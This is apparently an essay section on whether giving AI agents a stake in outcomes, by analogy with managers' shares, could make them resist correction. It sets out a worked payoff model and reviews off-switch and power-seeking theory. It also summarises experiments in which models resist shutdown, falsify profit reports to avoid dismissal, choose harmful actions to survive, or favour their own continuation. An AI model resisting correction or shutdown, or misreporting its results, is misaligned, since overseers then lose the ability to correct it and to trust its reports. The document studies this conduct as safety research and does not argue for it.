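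An ordinary share carries both cash-flow rights and votes, but a developer can give an AI agent the equivalent of either one alone. A reward tied to profit resembles cash-flow rights, since it may give the agent a reason to care about the result but no power over anyone. Authority resembles votes, and an agent that controls a shop's bank account may be hard to replace even if it gains nothing from the profit. Property provides some of both, because an agent can also use money it owns to get things done.

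An agent's motive for resisting would also differ from a manager's. Managers resist dismissal largely to keep their salaries, comforts and prestige. Their shares give them votes to resist with, but the cash-flow rights can make them less inclined to resist. Walkling and Long, for example, found that managers who stood to gain more from a takeover bid fought it less. An agent has no salary or office to protect, so its stake would make it resist correction only if its claim on the outcome gave it a reason to.

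The argument therefore requires that

- the agent acts so as to increase the value of its stake;
- it expects correction to lower that value;
- it has some way to resist, at a cost smaller than the loss it would avoid;
- nothing else in its training, such as a strong tendency to follow instructions, outweighs the gain;
- a larger stake raises the gain from resisting by more than it raises the cost.

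The first premise is easy to overlook because a person who receives shares already wants money. A trained system may instead pursue something that accompanied the reward during training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Similarly, an agent trained on long-run profit could come to pursue sales or customer praise. We could then predict little about its behavior from the percentage in its contract.

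### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, an agent receives a share α of an outcome. It expects the outcome to be 100 under its own plan and 90 after correction. Resisting correction always works and reduces the agent's payoff by 2.

If the agent keeps its claim after correction, it compares 100α − 2 with 90α. It resists when

10α > 2, or α > 20%

If correction cancels the claim, the agent compares 100α − 2 with nothing, and resists when

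100α > 2, or α > 2%

Now suppose the agent expects to keep its claim after correction and expects the outcome to be 110. By resisting, it would lose 10α plus another 2, so it never resists, however large its stake.

Correction could also cancel part of the agent's claim. If a fraction s of the claim survives and the agent expects an outcome of C after correction, it resists when α(100 − sC) > 2. The table gives the stake α above which the agent resists.

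| Part of the claim that survives | Agent expects 90 after correction | Agent expects 110 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | Never resists |
| Half | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| None | 2% | 2% |

If an agent keeps its whole stake after correction, a larger stake strengthens its incentive to resist only when it already expects the correction to make the outcome worse. An agent that expects an outcome of 100 with or without correction gains nothing by resisting, whether it owns 1% or 90%. If correction cancels the stake, the stake itself creates a conflict. An agent with 3% then resists a correction that it expects to raise the outcome from 100 to 110, because it would receive none of the improvement. What happens to the stake after correction can therefore matter more than its size.

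Whether an agent resists also depends on its chance of success. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, costs 2 whether or not it succeeds, and leaves the claim intact if it fails. An agent that would keep its whole claim after correction resists when 10αq > 2. At q = 0.5 the threshold stake rises from 20% to 40%, and at q = 0.2 or below no stake is large enough. If the agent's authority grows with its stake, q rises too, so the agent has both more reason to resist and more ability to do so, as a manager does after buying shares.

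The size of the stake matters in this example only because the cost of resisting stays at 2. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best, so an agent whose only reward is 1% of the outcome would make the same choices as one whose only reward is 50%. A larger stake changes the agent's choices only if some other part of its reward, such as a penalty for disobedience, does not grow with the stake. If a penalty raised the cost from 2 to 10, the agent that keeps its claim would never resist.

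If the agent's stake grows gradually, years of compliance at small stakes could also lead the owner to wrongly expect compliance at larger ones. In the first version of the example, an agent with a 5% or 15% stake accepts every such correction, but one with 25% resists.

### Why an agent might welcome correction

The agent in the example trusts its own forecasts, but an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to treat their objections as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to benefit a human but does not know exactly how much a given action would help or harm her. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

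Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot waits, a human who always chooses correctly allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The extra 4 is the expected harm that she prevents. More generally, with U for the action's value to her, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best choice is the smaller of

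Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

The first is the expected benefit from the good cases, and the second is the expected harm avoided in the bad ones. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting for such a human, and it gains whenever it thinks both good and bad results are possible.

Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below 1/3. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 would get only 10(1 − e) by waiting, so it would bypass anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

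They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here R measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her choices track her interests at all, the robot's uncertainty raises the first term, while confidence that the action is very good or very bad raises the second term.

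In this model, a stake can make the robot more willing to defer. If the robot receives a share α of the human's true benefit, the advantage of waiting becomes 4α in the numerical example, so a larger share gives it more reason to wait. This holds only if the stake is in what people actually want. If the stake is a share of reported profit, and the robot forecasts profit well, a human objection on ethical grounds gives it no information about its payoff, and it is back to comparing 100 with 90.

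Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. The model also covers only a single decision and assumes the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself. This is a particular worry when an agent's stake grows, because an agent with a long record of success may become more confident just as its authority expands.

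Later versions of the game support the role of uncertainty but complicate it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI can each have information that the other lacks. Giving either one more information can make the AI defer more or less, even though they share goals.

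### Agents that look far ahead

Alexander Turner and colleagues considered many possible goals at once in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a much simplified version, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one fixed outcome, or stay on and later choose any of three others. Suppose every ranking of the four outcomes is equally common across all possible goals. Shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the rankings, so a patient agent does best by staying on under the other three quarters. With 99 other outcomes, staying on would be best under 99% of the rankings.

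Patience matters because the benefits of keeping options open come later. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best behaviour for very farsighted agents tends to involve accumulating resources to the detriment of others. They caution that trained systems rarely find the best behaviour, and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

The theorems support the premise that an agent usually loses something when it is corrected, but they don't address the size of its stake. A stake is also a goal that somebody designed, not a random draw from all possible goals. An owner could set its terms so that the agent receives the same amount whether or not it is shut down early.

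Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a result about patience that bears more closely on long-run stakes. Under his assumptions, a more patient agent will bear greater costs to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns 1 a day, starting tomorrow, for as long as it runs, and values each day's earnings at a fraction γ of the previous day's. All its future earnings are worth

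γ ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 this is 9, and with γ = 0.99 it is 99. The patient agent would sacrifice up to eleven times as much today to avoid shutdown, although both agents earn the same each day. Lengthening an agent's horizon can therefore strengthen its motive to resist as much as greatly increasing its percentage would.

Thornley assumes that the agent cares about the results of manipulating the button but not about the manipulation itself. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much follows from such assumptions. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but once told to let go, he prefers to do so. An agent might similarly want to finish a project and still stop on request.

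In his paper on power-seeking, Thorstad makes a related point about agents with several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent therefore won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Thorstad is mainly arguing against the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Delaying a routine retraining takes far less ruthlessness, so his objection is weaker against the claim that a stake could make an agent resist correction. Even so, it means that only experiments can show whether an agent would actually resist.

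### Stakes in a badly measured outcome

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares reward functions to contracts. Neither can specify the right behaviour in every situation. Contracts still work because law and shared norms fill in much of what they leave out. The paper proposes research on AI systems that could also draw on law and norms.

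Their comparison helps explain where the gap between 100 and 90 might come from. Suppose an agent receives 10% of a shop's profit over five years, and nobody has told it whether it may sell customers' data. It sells the data, and when the owner finds out and forbids this, expected profit falls from 100 to 90. The owner has settled a question the contract left open, but the only effect on the agent's payoff is a loss of 1. With a 40% share, the loss would be 4. A larger share of an incomplete measure therefore makes the agent lose more by accepting the decisions that the measure left out.

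One remedy, suggested by the off-switch game, is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the owner wants rather than as definitive. Companies rely on something similar when directors can overrule a manager whose bonus formula has led to a foolish plan. Both arrangements work only while someone not bound by the formula can still overrule it.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that agents which plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, whether or not developers trained them by reinforcement learning. They think tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal this tendency. They propose that developers not be permitted to build such agents, and that governments tightly control the resources needed to do so.

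If they are right, good behaviour in tests offers little reassurance about the agents that would matter most. Tests could also do little to refute them, so their case depends heavily on theory of the kind Turner and Thornley developed, which rests on strong assumptions. They are concerned with how far ahead an agent plans and how capable it is, whatever percentage of the outcome it receives.

### Tests of shutdown and replacement

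Researchers ran many shutdown and replacement tests in 2025 and 2026. Some varied the agent's goal, its time horizon, the threat it faced or the identity of its successor. None of the tests described here gave otherwise identical agents different-sized stakes in an outcome, so none directly tests the argument that a growing stake could lead an agent to resist correction. Resistance from an agent without a stake cannot show that a stake causes resistance, but the tests are relevant to some of the argument's premises.

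An unfinished task gives an agent about the smallest stake it can have in continuing. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and let the model check a digital signature to confirm who had sent them. It ran 63,000 tests on seven models, with six reasons for stopping and ten points of interruption per session. Models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of tests on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on one of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

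In between 12% and 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the set of tasks, the model put the task ahead of the request. In others, it doubted that the request was genuine, said the work was nearly finished or gave no reason. In all three sets, models complied most often when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task, as one would expect if the value of finishing kept them going. Biyani and colleagues warn that stated reasons do not establish motives. If work already done acted like a growing stake, resistance should rise over a session. It rose from 0.3% to 1.2% on one benchmark, peaked mid-session on another and stayed flat in the developers' sessions.

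An agent can appear to resist correction when it only doubts who is asking. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's resistance rate on one benchmark rose from 0% to 23%. Their tests also begin when the request arrives, so they would miss an agent that had acted earlier to prevent the request.

Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who tried to shut down 13 models partway through a list of maths problems. The three most capable models kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply, and also when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them.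 These results suggest that a strong general drive to survive did not cause the resistance, at least in this task.

#### Threats to the agent's own future

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models routine jobs on a simulated company computer. In half of the 2,800 tasks, they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Separately, they varied whether the instructions mentioned a review for shortcuts. An automated judge looked for power-seeking, meaning that the model took resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. It flagged 2.00% of tasks with neither warning, 1.00% with the threat alone, and 2.14% with the review warning, with or without the threat.

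The threat therefore produced no visible increase in power-seeking. But each condition had 700 tasks, so these percentages represent only 14, 7, 15 and 15 cases, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those 51. The threat worked more like an incentive for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier and openly gave its pass rate as the reason.

Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert with the correct code and an instruction to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, with or without the threat, treating them as attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs. Grok 4's refusals doubled under the threat, which fits the argument better, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model with ten runs per condition.

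In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), four models prepared annual reports for a simulated company and were told that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All reports were correct for the two profitable years. The models reported a false profit in 7 of 20 runs for the first loss-making year and in 14 of 20 for the third loss-making year. This resembles a manager manipulating the figures that determine a bonus. But the threat of dismissal applied every year, so comparing the years cannot separate its effect from that of the losses. And although falsifying a report may make correction less likely, it is not a refusal to accept correction.

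#### Longer horizons and explicit goals

The same researchers then used 1,000 written scenarios in which the agent could either accept shutdown or survive by doing something harmful. To vary the agent's priorities, they added a sentence or two stressing the importance of the task, the model's value to society, or long-term benefits. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices.

| Model | Nothing added | Task | Model's value | Long-term benefits |
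|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2% | 46.4% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 9.9% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3% | 14.1% | 10.5% | 7.8% |

All three models made more harmful choices with a longer horizon, but emphasizing the task had a larger effect in each. The long-term wording also allowed for sacrificing someone's interests, which could by itself explain some of the increase. The models were small and chose between written options, so the figures are a poor guide to what a leading agent would do with real powers.

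In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) switched an explicit long-term goal on and off in 400 scenarios with five agents. Each agent also had a harmless short task that it could complete honestly. The long-term goal increased covert misconduct more than pressure or any other factor they varied. But the goals, such as self-preservation and influence, conflict with an owner's interests much more than a share of the profit does. The benchmark was also built from scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved when given such a goal and a hint to pursue it, so it probably overstates the goal's effect in ordinary work.

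#### When something of the agent survives

In the worked example, the threshold falls from 20% to 2% when correction cancels the claim. The closest experiment is in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026). They asked 23 models to judge 1,000 software upgrades twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model showed bias if it favoured keeping the old system when it played that system, but favoured installing the new one when it played the replacement. The rate of bias ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 models were above 40%.

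For two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B, they also changed the instructions.

| Added to the instructions | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The researchers will compare answers with a competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
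| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Bias fell when the successor was a continuation of the old model, as the example predicts if part of the agent's claim carries over. The drop of 8.7 points in the standard version is fairly reliable because repeated runs differed little. The drop in the reasoning version was larger but is less certain, because the starting figure varied by about 15 points between runs.

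Across the models, bias was also weaker when the replacement led by more on the benchmarks. This fits the premise that resistance depends on what the agent expects correction to achieve. But the models may have been arguing for the role they were assigned. A low bias score also doesn't always reflect good judgement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted replacement by systems with worse results.

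Training can also strengthen an agent's apparent interest in its own future. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports on models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on text arguing against shutdown. One version of the text described the model's own stake in continuing. Another omitted that stake but still recommended keeping the model running, citing practical losses such as unfinished work. The version with the personal stake produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour in later conversations. This comparison comes closest to switching a stake on and off in training, but the stake existed only in the wording of the examples, and the model received nothing. One typical conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because the model argued its case clearly, without refusing or deceiving anyone.

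In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points that way but has serious limitations. They did not estimate how likely the behaviour is. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use.

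### Which corporate findings carry over

The most useful corporate evidence comes from pyramids and dual-class companies, where firm value rose with cash-flow rights and fell with extra voting power. If the same distinction matters for AI agents, expanding an agent's authority is more dangerous than increasing its reward, and doing both calls for the most caution. But the corporate results concern firm value, and an agent with a large reward and limited authority could still resist correction if it would cancel the agent's claim to that reward.

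Share prices after founders' deaths also suggest that protection from dismissal can outlast the ability that earned it. An AI agent that earned wide authority in one market could keep it after the market changed. Making the agent's permissions expire unless somebody renews them would prevent this, although few founders would accept the same condition on their voting rights.

The dispute over endogeneity applies almost unchanged to AI agents. An agent would probably receive more authority because it had performed well, so comparing trusted agents with new ones would mix the effects of authority and ability. AI developers can do what corporate researchers could not and assign stakes randomly. They could give copies of the same agent identical powers and stakes of 1%, 10% or 50%, and vary whether correction cancels the stake.

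The turning points estimated for companies can't be applied numerically to an AI agent, because they come from firms with boards, shareholder votes and takeover bids, and they vary widely even there. The 20% and 2% in the worked example come from invented payoffs. They would be 10% and 1% if resisting lowered the agent's payoff by 1 instead of 2.
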